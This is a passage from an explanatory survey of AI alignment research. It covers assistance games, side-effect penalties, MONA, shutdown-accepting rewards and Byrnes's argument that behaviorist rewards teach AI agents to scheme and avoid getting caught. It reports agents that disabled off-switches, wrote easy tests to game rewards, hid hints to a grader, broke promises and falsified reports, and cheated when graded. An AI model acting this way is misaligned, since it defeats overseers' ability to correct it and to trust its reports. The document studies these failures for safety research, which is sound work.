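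In a game like this, an assistant can have a reason to accept correction. Suppose it thinks an action has a 70 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 7 if they reliably veto bad actions, and 5 if they make the wrong call one time in five.

Until recently, researchers had tested this only in small worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a person build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. Both receive +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

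A standard algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by keeping the person from building. Their own algorithm worked much better. It trains a network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, then uses the predictions to plan.

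A simulated person needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with this assistant, which built 26 percent of the house. The simulated person still needed 241 with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed by how the new assistant responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two blocks of something it had built wrong, it removed the rest.

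*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that earlier learning methods for assistance games perform well in experiments, but that none provably plays them optimally. Finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general. The paper proposes learning methods for a narrower class, communication games.

Byrnes doubts that assistance games make progress on the problems he worries about. One reason is the difficulty of finding human values among an agent's unlabeled concepts. He also suspects that algorithms compatible with this approach would be much less powerful than the ones he expects. A third reason is "the problem of fully updated deference", which is that an agent defers only while it has something to learn. After long experience, the assistant above might be 99 percent sure the action is good. Acting would then be worth 9.8 and waiting for a person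 who is wrong one time in five would be worth 7.9, so the assistant would stop waiting.

Defenders can answer that an assistant with good reasons for its confidence will overrule people mostly when they are wrong, but this holds only if the true goal was among those the assistant considered possible at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the same condition for their own method. If the true goal was missing, more evidence can make the assistant confident of a false one, and it then stops deferring to people when it most needs correction.

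Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that an assistance game doesn't reward an assistant for fooling the person it helps, because the reward depends on that person's real goal. An assistant trained on human ratings, by contrast, can gain by fooling the raters. In Minecraft, the training program could compute the true reward because it had the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models this way too, using a list of written tasks, a simulated user, and a second language model that judges whether the conversation achieved the task. The assistant could then gain by fooling the judge, though no longer by fooling the user.

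### Penalizing side effects

A designer can also encourage caution without requiring the agent to work out anyone's wishes. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe that serious accidents tend to interfere with many goals. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which one is right.

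Their method is attainable utility preservation. The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the return it could get under that reward function if it took action $a$ now and acted as well as possible afterward. The agent doesn't pursue these rewards. It only pays a penalty for changing how much of them it could get, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

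$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, and a robot that does nothing could get 4, 5 and 6 from them, for a total of 15. If it shoves a crate into a corner and can never get it out again, it could get only 2, 5 and 3. The changes add up to 5. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the setting in most of the experiments, the penalty is 0.67 × 5/15 = 0.22. A step around the crate that changes the values to 4, 5 and 5 has a penalty of 0.04, so a short detour gets a smaller penalty than the shove.

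Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, usually with 30 random auxiliary rewards, though as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve many others.

A cautious enough agent might do nothing. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can get nothing from any auxiliary reward, so the fraction in the formula equals 1. With a reward of 1 for the goal and $\lambda$ = 0.67, the agent is left with 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the penalty for finishing the task exceeds the reward, and the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, so that the first useful behavior is also fairly cautious, though the designer still has to know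 when to stop.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in what the agent could get from the auxiliary rewards, which is meant to make it accept shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off-switch would greatly increase what the agent could get, so it should carry a large penalty. But when tested, the basic version of the agent disabled the switch.

The formula compares outcomes only one step ahead. For example, with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on and the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, although disabling the switch determines whether the agent gets 250 or almost nothing. Turner and colleagues propose comparing disabling the switch and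 then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing from the start. An agent that does nothing from the start has shut down by the end of the comparison, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, researchers have mostly looked at language-model agents' side effects when evaluating finished models. Some developers also use separate guard programs that block actions that would be hard to reverse. *RLVP* (2026) instead adds penalties during training for intermediate steps that an automatic check can identify as violations. Agents trained on the penalty alone again learned to do nothing, and never completed the task in any run. The paper's method keeps the reward for the outcome, adds credit for doing what is required, and starts training with a few scripted demonstrations so that the agent encounters the permitted route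 at all.

### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind limit how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick in one step and profit from it in a later one. The method in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cuts this link. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training scores each action only by its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's approval $r^A$:

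$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

The approval is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, and the overseer must make it without waiting to see how things turn out. The agent can therefore still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer beforehand.

In the main example, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. One of the problems is to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. The first model could write ten correct tests that all use triangles with two equal sides, and then pass them with a program that always answers "True".

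The table uses invented scores with the real weights. The score for the tests counts one tenth as much as the score for the code, and the code loses 0.002 for each character.

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of its own tests the code passes | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for length | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favors easy tests because it credits the choice of tests with the total reward. MONA credits that choice with 0.1 whether the tests are easy or hard, so the agent has no incentive to choose easy ones.

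Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The ordinary agents learned to write easy tests. Their measured reward was high, but their code did badly on good tests the researchers had held back. The agents trained with MONA had lower measured reward and did better on the held-back tests, although both groups had received the same kinds of score. The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave it room to improve, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

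MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. The agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, and it still has a reason to make a bad action look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a single step is easier to check than a long plan, and that designers can shrink the steps until they can judge them. They also found that a careless choice of approval undoes the benefit. In another experiment, they let a frozen model finish the task and used the score of the result as the approval, and the agent learned to pass that model hidden hints.

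How much capability an agent loses under MONA depends on how well the overseer can judge its actions. If the approval exactly matched the long-term value of each action under the best policy, MONA would find the best policy. A real overseer will miss some good ideas. In a 2016 game of Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder, and an agent that needed their approval would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for agents whose behavior people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for present systems, whose developers can still catch most attempts to game the reward and patch it.

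*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests what happens when the approval has to be learned. It uses one of the original paper's grid worlds, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs, while the agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with small trained classifiers. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time.

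Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most results come from a single run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The 11.9 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how much learned approval reduces performance, and the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

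### Staying in control or ending up in control

MONA and the side-effect penalty both depend on what the agent does along the way. Byrnes gives a general reason why this could matter for keeping agents correctable. He contrasts an agent that wants "the humans will remain in control" with one that wants only "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". The second agent could take power from people now and give it back much later.

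An agent running a paperclip factory could follow one of two plans. The first makes a thousand paperclips and keeps the managers in charge throughout. The second locks the managers out for a year, makes a million paperclips, and then returns control to them. The managers are in charge at the end of both plans, so an agent that cares only about the end prefers the second, while one that cares about what happens along the way can prefer the first.

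Byrnes's rough proposal is an agent that rates each plan separately on how well it fits the idea of many paperclips and the idea of people staying in control, then picks a plan that does well on both. The agent would still care about the future. Byrnes expects any powerful AI system to have preferences about the distant future, and he criticizes people who think they can build one without them.

Byrnes wants the agent to judge each plan as a whole by whether people are in control. Adding a reward for every day that people are in control wouldn't be quite the same, because the rewards add up. An agent might then seize control for a month if this secured ten extra years of human control afterward. Judging whole plans requires the agent to have a concept of people being in control and apply it to its own plans, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that reliably produces this. His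 proposal describes what the agent should want but doesn't include code.

### Rewards for accepting shutdown

Several researchers have tried to write exact rules for an agent that accepts shutdown. In an early attempt, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulated an agent in several toy universes and found that it was corrigible. The paper also proved that the agent is corrigible in a broad range of universes that meet a condition about preserving the agent's reward function.

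The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents that have no preference about how long they run. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained agents in grid worlds where they collect coins before they shut down and can press a button to delay the shutdown. The agent plays the same world many times in a row. Its reward for episode number $i$ is

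$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where $c$ is the value of the coins it collected, $m$ is the most it could have collected in an episode of that length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $n$ is how often it has already chosen this length. The factor $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward.

Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long one twice. In the third episode, choosing the long one again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing the short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻¹ ≈ 1.11. The agent can't tell which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing each half the time. Whichever it chooses, it earns more by collecting more coins. Agents trained with this reward learned to do both, while agents with an ordinary reward settled on the length that offered the most coins. The reward depends on earlier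 episodes, so it departs from the standard form.

Choosing randomly between episode lengths in a coin game is very different from letting people switch you off, but Thornley argues that the two are connected because resisting shutdown nearly always means giving something up. If an agent has to give up one coin to block the switch, it ends up with one coin fewer whether the episode is short or long. An agent that compares only episodes of the same length therefore loses by resisting and gains nothing from the extra time. This gives it no reason to resist when it must give something up, but it might still resist if it could do so for free. In later work, Thornley's group used the same reward to fine-tune a language model, which kept choosing randomly between lengths in situations it had not trained on. That result doesn't show whether the model would let people shut it down when it had a real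 task to finish.

Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five rewards in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The fourth extends the side-effect penalty above. Nayebi uses large gaps between the weights instead of a true lexicographic order, which works because the task reward has an upper limit. If the task can never earn more than 1, and the smallest breach of a safety rule costs 0.01 before weighting, any weight above 100 on that rule is enough to make the penalty exceed the task reward.

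Nayebi proves that an agent with these rewards stays corrigible in a version of the off-switch problem. For longer tasks, the proof gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation, even if the agent makes small errors in learning each reward and in planning. The conditions are difficult to meet because a designer would need a learned measure of truthfulness that stays accurate while a capable agent searches for ways to score well on it. The theorem assumes that accuracy.

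Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation (2025) turns any goal that can be made corrigible into a version that accepts changes. An agent usually resists a new goal because it expects to achieve less of the old one afterward. Hudson therefore has the agent predict how much reward it would earn if it could prevent the change at no cost. If it accepts the change, that prediction determines its reward. An agent that expects 100 from keeping its goal gets 100 for letting people replace it, so resisting would only waste effort. Because the agent could gain by exaggerating, the method has it make each prediction without regard to the rewards that later depend on it. In two grid-world experiments, agents learned such goals and then behaved as intended.

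The transformation works only if the agent tries to maximize the reward and judges its options by what they cause. Many safety researchers hope that agents will not come to care about reward itself, but the method offers little for such agents. Byrnes objects that such proposals describe a motivation without explaining how to produce it. He asks why a designer who could write the motivation as exact code would not put that code directly into the agent's planner and skip reward training. A supporter can answer that the transformed goal is a reward function, so the designer can train the agent on it. The agent might still learn a different goal, as the agents in CoinRun did.

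### What a small test can leave out

Most of these agents operated in grids where they could move in four directions or wait. The off-switch was one square, and an agent could resist shutdown only by stepping on it. Such an experiment can show whether a reward function discourages one known misdeed, but not what an agent would do if it could also persuade the person at the switch, copy itself to another computer, or do something else that nobody thought to include in the grid.

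Results may also change as agents improve. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximizes an imperfect reward function, unless the designer puts an astronomical amount of information into that function. An agent of limited ability can improve on the present state of affairs with the same kind of reward, so a good result from a weak agent does not show that the reward is safe for a strong one.

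Failures in small worlds are more informative. Turner and colleagues' basic agent disabled its off-switch because the formula penalized it for a difference of 1 instead of 250. A more capable agent with the same formula would face the same penalty.

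## The argument that rewards based only on behavior teach concealment

The agent in Heath's grid world could score twice if it blocked the camera that was watching it. In July 2025, Steven Byrnes argued that the problem is more general, and that nearly every reward function in use would teach a capable agent to avoid getting caught, even though the designer wants it to avoid doing wrong. He expects such an agent to scheme, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to act against its overseers.

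### Behaviorist rewards

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from behaviorism, a twentieth-century school of psychology that, in his deliberate caricature, rejected all talk of thoughts and feelings and studied only what an animal does. A non-behaviorist reward depends partly on what happens inside the agent, such as what it is thinking about.

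Both main traditions of reward design are behaviorist. One rewards states of the world, such as a high game score, and the other uses a reward model that scores only the text a language model writes. Written reasoning arguably counts as behavior too, since the model also produces it.

Byrnes is again not writing mainly about language models, but he thinks the argument applies equally to future ones whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

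### The premises

1. A behaviorist reward depends on what the agent visibly does and what happens in the world, whatever the agent's motives were.

2. An agent can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it and receiving a penalty.

3. No overseer notices every violation, especially in borderline cases.

4. Some unnoticed violations earn more than obedience would have. Training therefore penalizes rule-breaking inconsistently but penalizes getting caught consistently.

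5. Training keeps adjusting the agent's value function to predict reward more accurately. Where "breaking rules is bad" and "getting caught is bad" make different predictions, the second predicts better.

6. A capable agent can tell these cases apart and will apply what it learned from small deceptions to large ones.

Byrnes concludes that the agent will come to want to break rules whenever it can do so unnoticed. He leaves aside whether it would ever get the chance.

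To support the last premise, he observes that there is no sharp line between flattery and manipulation, or between leaving out a detail barely worth mentioning and hiding evidence of what one did. After criticism from a reader, he gave this point less weight.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent gains 2 by breaking a rule and loses 10 if the overseer notices, while following the rule earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of getting caught, the expected reward for breaking the rule is

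$$2 - 10p$$

| Situation | Chance of getting caught | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Closely watched | 50% | −3 |
| Poorly watched | 5% | +1.5 |

If the two situations are equally common, an agent that can't tell them apart averages −0.75 for breaking the rule, so it does best by always obeying. An agent that can tell them apart does best by obeying when closely watched and breaking the rule otherwise, which earns 0.75 on average. Both agents have the same reward function, and the first behaves better only because it can't tell when it is being closely watched.

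A heavier penalty helps but doesn't remove the problem. With a penalty of 100, breaking the rule in the poorly watched situation has an expected reward of 2 − 5 = −3, so the agent stops. But the expected reward for breaking it is still positive wherever the chance of getting caught is below 2 percent.

The calculation identifies the policy that earns the most reward, but training may not find that policy. Byrnes admits that reinforcement learning generally doesn't find the highest-earning policy in a world as complicated as the real one. Most of his article therefore responds to arguments that an agent might turn out better than the calculation suggests.

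### Traps and better overseers

Developers can set up a false opportunity to misbehave, called a honeypot, and penalize the agent for taking it. Byrnes recommends honeypots for checking whether an agent is safe, but doubts that they would change what it wants. He imagines a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the prison unguarded and the front door open, the prisoner will leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him wanting to be free. Byrnes likewise expects a penalized agent to get better at telling traps from real opportunities.

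The comparison with a prisoner assumes part of what it is supposed to show. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, while an agent gets many of its desires from training. Honeypots might help more if an agent encountered them before it could recognize them. Byrnes considered this in an earlier dialogue, in which he argued both sides before deciding between them. He answered that honeypots for serious crimes don't catch the mild flattery and small omissions that also earn reward.

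Another approach is to improve the overseers along with the agent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reinforcement learning when the reward function gets smarter as the agent does. For example, AI assistants could help people notice what the agent is doing. Byrnes first replied that the assistants would be imperfect and would end up scheming too.

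Rohin Shah, who worked on both goal misgeneralization and MONA, objected that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Developers could also start with a human who isn't scheming and have each trusted assistant help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted the objection and revised the passage, though he doubts the plan for other reasons.

In the worked example, Shah's standard corresponds to a 20 percent chance of getting caught. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 10, breaking the rule increases expected reward only where the chance is lower than that. If overseers catch a quarter of violations in every kind of situation the agent can recognize, breaking the rule has an expected reward of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 in all of them. Byrnes's argument therefore requires that the agent be able to predict where overseers miss enough violations to make the risk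 worthwhile, not just that they miss some.

Byrnes replies that good overseers may prevent misconduct without changing what the agent would do if it were sure of not getting caught. He compares the agent to a small child who loves climbing trees and wants to climb the highest mountain in the world. It is easy to keep the child from climbing it but hard to keep the child from wanting to. An agent that never profited from breaking a rule might still work out that the penalty depends on getting caught, and so rate a perfectly hidden violation at +2. Or it might simply have learned to dislike breaking the rule. Both agents would behave the same way in training, so the reward function alone can't determine which one the developer gets.

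### Short rewards and simple rules

Shah also pointed out that developers score actions over a limited period. A scheme that succeeds only after that period gets no reward in training, so training doesn't encourage the agent to pursue it. Byrnes agrees that this probably limits the damage in current language models, which as far as he knows don't interact with the real world during a training task. He thinks that may change as developers trade safety for capability.

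Byrnes denies that short rewards lead to short plans in agents that plan with a model of the world. He gives the example of his ten-year-old, who is pursuing a thirty-year career plan. This shows that long plans can come from short experience, but not that they are likely to involve deceiving anyone.

Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make agents much less capable. He also worries that training meant to produce only short-term desires could produce long-term ones by accident. Shah answered that this second worry is a reason to think the approach might go wrong, not that it is doomed, and Byrnes agreed.

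Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so an agent may learn the simpler version and keep it. Byrnes answers that agents already learn exceptions when doing so increases their reward. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue.

A violation that an overseer will miss is harder to recognize than a blue ghost. The game also rewards catching a blue ghost every time, while an agent that wrongly guesses it won't be caught receives the full penalty. The simple rule might therefore survive until the agent becomes a good judge of its overseers, which is also when Byrnes thinks agents become dangerous.

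### The same argument against non-behaviorist rewards

One reader asked why the argument should apply only to behaviorist rewards. Suppose developers penalize an agent whenever a detector finds signs of deceptive thinking inside it. If the detector misses some deceptive thoughts, training favors those thoughts, and the agent may learn to produce the internal signs of sincerity without being sincere. In the worked example, $p$ would be the chance that the detector finds the thought.

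Byrnes partly agreed. He said the argument also applies to some non-behaviorist rewards, such as curiosity. A bonus for surprise depends on the agent's internal state but not on its honesty. Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an agent harder to align.

A reward that depends on the agent's thoughts is therefore safer only if it depends on the relevant thoughts and keeps detecting them as the agent learns. Byrnes believes human social drives show this is possible, and other researchers have begun to test rewards based on language models' internal signals.

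### Whether the agent comes to want reward

Alex Turner has argued that reward shapes what an agent does without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites him for the point that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or having an internal concept of reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the end of the level, which was not what its reward measured.

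Two thought experiments in Byrnes's dialogue suggest when an agent might start to want the reward itself. In one, a machine gives a person a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. The person starts to want cookies and would gladly take them straight from the machine. In the other, someone behind a one-way mirror activates a device in the person's brain whenever the person looks at a wispy cloud. The person starts to like looking at wispy clouds and doesn't immediately stop after learning about the device.

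The cookie makes the difference, because the person sees it just before the reward arrives. A developer could therefore lower the risk by not showing an agent any sign of its grade in advance.

Byrnes accepts much of this. He expects agents to care explicitly about what their graders think, but his argument doesn't depend on that. An agent could dislike the kinds of cheating that people can recognize without ever thinking about graders. It would still be willing to cheat in ways people can't recognize.

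He also thinks training gradually removes better motives. Suppose an agent earns a reward for saying something it believes. Eventually it says something it is only 95 percent sure of, then 90 percent, and the reward is just as high. After enough of these cases, the agent values making the statement and no longer cares whether it believes what it says.

### Fitting desires to the reward too closely or too loosely

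A designer could try to protect good motives by limiting how far training changes the agent's desires. Byrnes sees a dilemma here. If the desires fit the reward too closely, the agent exploits every error in the reward function, for example by forcing people to give it good feedback.

If training stops adjusting an agent's desires earlier, they may keep something good that further training would have removed. But the desires will then depend on the order in which the agent happened to learn things and on how it extends its early concepts to new situations. For example, an agent that learned to respect people's wishes in an office might have to decide what that means for a patient in a coma, with no further reward to guide it.

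Byrnes has no solution to this dilemma. He thinks stopping all such learning after a fixed time is too crude, and that blocking particular changes in particular situations may be better. Some other safety proposals, such as Hudson's corrigibility transformation, need a close fit.

### Evidence that training makes models seek reward

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured whether language models become more reward-seeking as training continues. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that shares its developers' goals, so reward-seeking is hard to observe.

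Sometimes a user's request accidentally conflicts with what a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a case in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a model may suspect that a prompt like this is a test, so the researchers needed a way to change its beliefs without using the prompt.

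They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference, and $D$ is the other party's. If a model uses the feature 70 percent of the time when the grader prefers it and 40 percent when the leadership does, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents had to include an opposing party because a model that wanted to please users might otherwise assume that users shared the grader's taste.

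To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader.

They then tested four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The models' choices between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

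In the honesty test, the documents described agents whose instructions prevented them from finishing a task. The grader rewarded either secretly breaking the instructions to finish the task or admitting failure, and OpenAI's leadership wanted the other. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
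|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading the documents, the late version had broken the promise about 87 percent of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat. With this training, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

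The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the results support Byrnes's premise that training brings an agent's motives closer to its reward. They also suggest that Turner's distinction is partly a matter of degree, since the same model became more sensitive to its grader over time.

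The experiment is weaker evidence about concealment. The researchers varied what the model believed the grader wanted, but not how likely it thought it was to get caught. Some of the documents also described a grader that rewarded secret violations. The late model acted on its belief about the grader, but the study doesn't show that ordinary training would have taught it that belief.

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic got a result that fits Byrnes's picture less well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat. But on requests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to comply with harmful requests by telling it that it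 would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

So the cheating spread less widely than Byrnes's last premise suggests. The model also behaved worse when it expected to be graded, whereas an agent that had learned only to avoid getting caught should behave worse when it thinks nobody is watching. But a scheming agent would also refuse a harmful request that looked like a test, so the refusals don't rule out scheming.

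Seeking reward also doesn't always lead to long-term scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on its current task, which gives it little reason to wait years for an opportunity. It adds that training could plausibly produce several similar motives, with different risks. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current models' misconduct is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a general drive to do well in training and tests.

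### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Some researchers are trying to predict when training will make a model seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests the framework on several training setups and models. *Physics of RL* proposes the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

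The variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If these are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 chances to learn a skill that is useful for only one kind, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only 10. In either case, working out what the grader rewards can help on all 10,000 attempts.

*Physics of RL* explores the hypothesis in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also helps with many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward, so usefulness across tasks can't by itself define reward-seeking.

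If the hypothesis holds for large models, varying the training tasks, a standard remedy for goal misgeneralization, may work less well. Varying the coin's position helped the CoinRun agents learn to pursue the coin. But a model that can predict how it will be graded can score well on any variation of the tasks, so training it on more variations may reinforce the wrong goal.

### What the argument can establish without experiments

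Part of Byrnes's case follows from the definition of a behaviorist reward. If an honest agent and a scheming one do the same things in training, a behaviorist reward function gives them the same score, so training cannot favor the honest one until their behavior differs.

Whether a given training run teaches concealment depends on the learning algorithm, the model's tendencies before the run, how often violations increase reward, and how early the agent learns to predict its overseers, so reasoning alone can't settle the question. Byrnes calls behaviorist rewards "doomed", but his premises give only a good reason to expect concealment from a sufficiently capable agent unless one of these factors prevents it.

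Another reader of Byrnes's work proposed toy models that could test the argument. In the simplest, an agent learns to use information, but the designer wants it to ignore some of it, such as tests that a coding agent sometimes sees. In a harder version, the agent learns to generalize, but the designer wants to prevent one particular generalization. Researchers would try many non-behaviorist rewards in these models, including penalties on internal activity associated with misconduct early in training. They could then record which rewards lead to misconduct quickly, slowly or not at all.

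The same reader suggested studying inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that some unwanted behavior is acceptable in that setting. This is meant to keep the model from learning a general habit of defying instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that earlier studies found this partly effective, though it can still lead to bad behavior in new situations.

Someone else asked whether computer simulations of many interacting agents could search for good reward functions. Byrnes agrees that designers will need trial and error to set the strength of different drives, but he thinks theory must first identify a family of reward functions that contains some good ones. He also warns that success in a simulation may not carry over to the real world, since an AI that learned compassion among other AIs could still be indifferent to humans.

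## Evidence from brains about innate rewards

Byrnes's main evidence that a better reward function exists comes from people. He holds that the human brain learns from an inborn reward function, and most people care about their friends even when the friends are far away and would never find out about a betrayal. If every reward function led agents to learn concealment, people should gradually learn to cheat whenever they felt sure of getting away with it, but most don't.

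Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. A powerful being gives someone a button that hurts aliens who live too far away ever to affect that person. Pressing it would still feel bad, because the person would think about the aliens' suffering, and Byrnes considers that feeling as real as the pain of stubbing a toe. An AI that receives a penalty only when it gets caught would have no such deterrent.

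For this to prove that another kind of reward function is possible, people's concern for each other must come from an inborn reward, and not mainly from their upbringing or intelligence. Byrnes has therefore tried to work out how the brain could compute such a reward.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The learning part includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its rules are mostly inborn and include the reward function.

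Marblestone, who thinks AI research has neglected training signals, explains in Asterisk why these rules have to be elaborate. Evolution had to reward more immediate things, such as food, warmth, play and company, because rewards for survival or reproduction alone would come far too late for an animal to learn from them.

The steering part has simple senses of its own. For example, Byrnes thinks a region of the brainstem detects spiders from patterns of blobs and movement. Such a detector may react to a centipede by mistake and miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still.

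A detector like this can't recognize a compliment, because that requires concepts such as "colleague" and "admire", which each person learns during their life. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a particular friend, so the steering part has no labels for anything in the learned model. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors between the two parts. Each predictor uses activity from the cortex to predict the upcoming value of one signal in the steering part. It then adjusts based on the difference between the actual signal and its prediction.

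Suppose a child sees a spider for the first time. The brainstem's detector sets the alarm signal to 1, while the alarm predictor's output is only 0.2. The error is 0.8, so the predictor strengthens its connections from whatever is active in the cortex, including the new concept of a spider. After a few more spiders, the word "spider" alone may raise the output to 0.9. The steering part can then respond to the prediction as if its own detector had fired, even though it does not represent the word's meaning.

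### Why an unseen spider has to count

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses spiders to explain why these predictors must feed into the reward function. A hidden spider is as dangerous as one in plain view, but genes can build a detector only for the visible one.

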